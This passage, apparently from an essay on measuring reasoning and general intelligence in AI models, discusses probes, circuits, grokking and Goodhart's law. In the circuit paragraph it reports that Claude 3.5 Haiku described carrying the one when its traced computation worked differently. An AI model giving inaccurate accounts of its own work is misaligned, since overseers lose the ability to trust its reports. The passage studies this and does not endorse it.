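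Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite estimates that models can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in typical jobs, but these date from 2023, so they can't describe the systems that Chen and colleagues had in mind. They also cite a forecast that AI automation will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. Productivity is a proxy for capability too, and could stay low because of cost, regulation or firms' habits.

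Even perfect measurement wouldn't settle the whole dispute. Legg and Hutter's formula gives an agent a score but doesn't specify what score makes it "generally" intelligent. Chen and colleagues set that level by comparison with ordinary people, while their critics ask for greater reliability than the achievements demonstrate. Some concepts may not suit a single scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt think poverty and social exclusion don't, and would represent them with several measures chosen for the purpose at hand. If intelligence is like poverty in this way, the two sides could agree on every measure and still disagree about what to call intelligent.

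### Looking inside the model

If what matters is how a model produces its answers, researchers could try to measure that directly. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to predict something from these numbers, such as whether an answer is correct:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*h* + *c*))).

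Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights, *w*·*h* is the weighted sum, and *c* is a constant. Researchers choose *w* and *c* to fit labelled examples. A circuit is a set of components inside the model that together carry out a computation. Researchers identify a circuit by tracing how the components affect one another, and check it by altering a component to see whether the output changes as expected.

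Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used probes to look for factual knowledge that models don't express. They defined knowledge of a question as the share of pairs of right and wrong answers in which a scoring method ranks the right answer higher. One method used the probability the model gave to each answer, and another used a probe on its activations. Across three models, the probes found about 40% more knowledge on average. In some cases a probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts. This is good evidence that activations contain information missing from ordinary answers. But recognising a supplied answer is easier than recalling it, so the result doesn't show that better prompting would bring the answer out.

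A probe can also work well for one ability and poorly for another. In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado and colleagues (2025) fitted probes to a model's activations after it had processed a question but before it began to answer. Probes fitted on trivia questions could predict whether the model would answer correctly, including on other sets of factual questions, but they worked much less well on questions that required mathematical reasoning. The probes therefore hadn't found a general sign that the model would succeed.

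Circuits explain more than probes do. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of components estimated the sum, another determined that its last digit was 5, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had done this, the model instead described carrying the one. The circuit is strong evidence that the model computes such sums rather than recalling each one. Harding and Sharadin had to infer this from changes in the answers. But the method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts tested, and adding two numbers is far simpler than most of what people call reasoning. Freiesleben's doubts about internal mechanisms are based on this gap between what researchers can explain and what people call reasoning.

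### When a probe is one more indicator

A probe reads a model's internal state, but what it detects depends on the examples researchers used to fit it. Suppose a developer labels each example by whether the model solved a problem, and some of the solutions come from leaked answers. The probe will learn to detect whatever goes with a correct answer, including signs of recall. In the coaching equations, scores depended on *θ* + *k*, the sum of ability and coaching, so a probe fitted to those scores would also estimate *θ* + *k* and repeat their error.

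Better labels reduce this problem, for example if researchers use only test questions they wrote after the model finished training. They still have to decide which questions require reasoning, so the dispute over the construct remains. Goodhart's law also applies to probes. If a developer trains a model to get high readings from a probe, the training may change the activations the probe uses without improving the ability.

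Experiments on circuits go further, because they test whether a component causes the answer or only accompanies it. The closest parallel to what happened with temperature comes from a very small model. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues studied a network that had learned to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours. During training, it first memorised the examples and did badly on new ones, and much later its accuracy on new ones rose suddenly. They found that it added by representing each number as angles on several circles and combining the angles. They then measured how well the network did when they kept only the parts of its output that this method uses. This measure improved steadily before the sudden rise in accuracy, so it distinguished addition from memorised answers while the test scores still showed almost no ability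 to add.

The measure depended on a theory of how that network adds, much as Regnault's scale depended on air. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) found that some networks learn a different method for the same task. A measure designed for the first method could give a low reading for a network that adds well by the second.

A theory of reasoning would therefore have to identify what all reasoning systems have in common, whatever their method, without referring to their test scores. This is easy for addition, because arithmetic determines the right answer to every sum, and a circuit either computes it or doesn't. Nobody has a comparable account of reasoning in general. The theory would also have to predict, from a model's internals, which new problems the model will fail and roughly how often. Researchers would still test the model on those problems, but a surprising score could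 then show that the theory was wrong, as Joule's experiments did for Thomson's first scale. If a developer had trained a model specifically for every available benchmark, the theory would have to identify how learning algebra differs inside a model from learning the tests' recurring tricks, and determine how much each contributes to the score.
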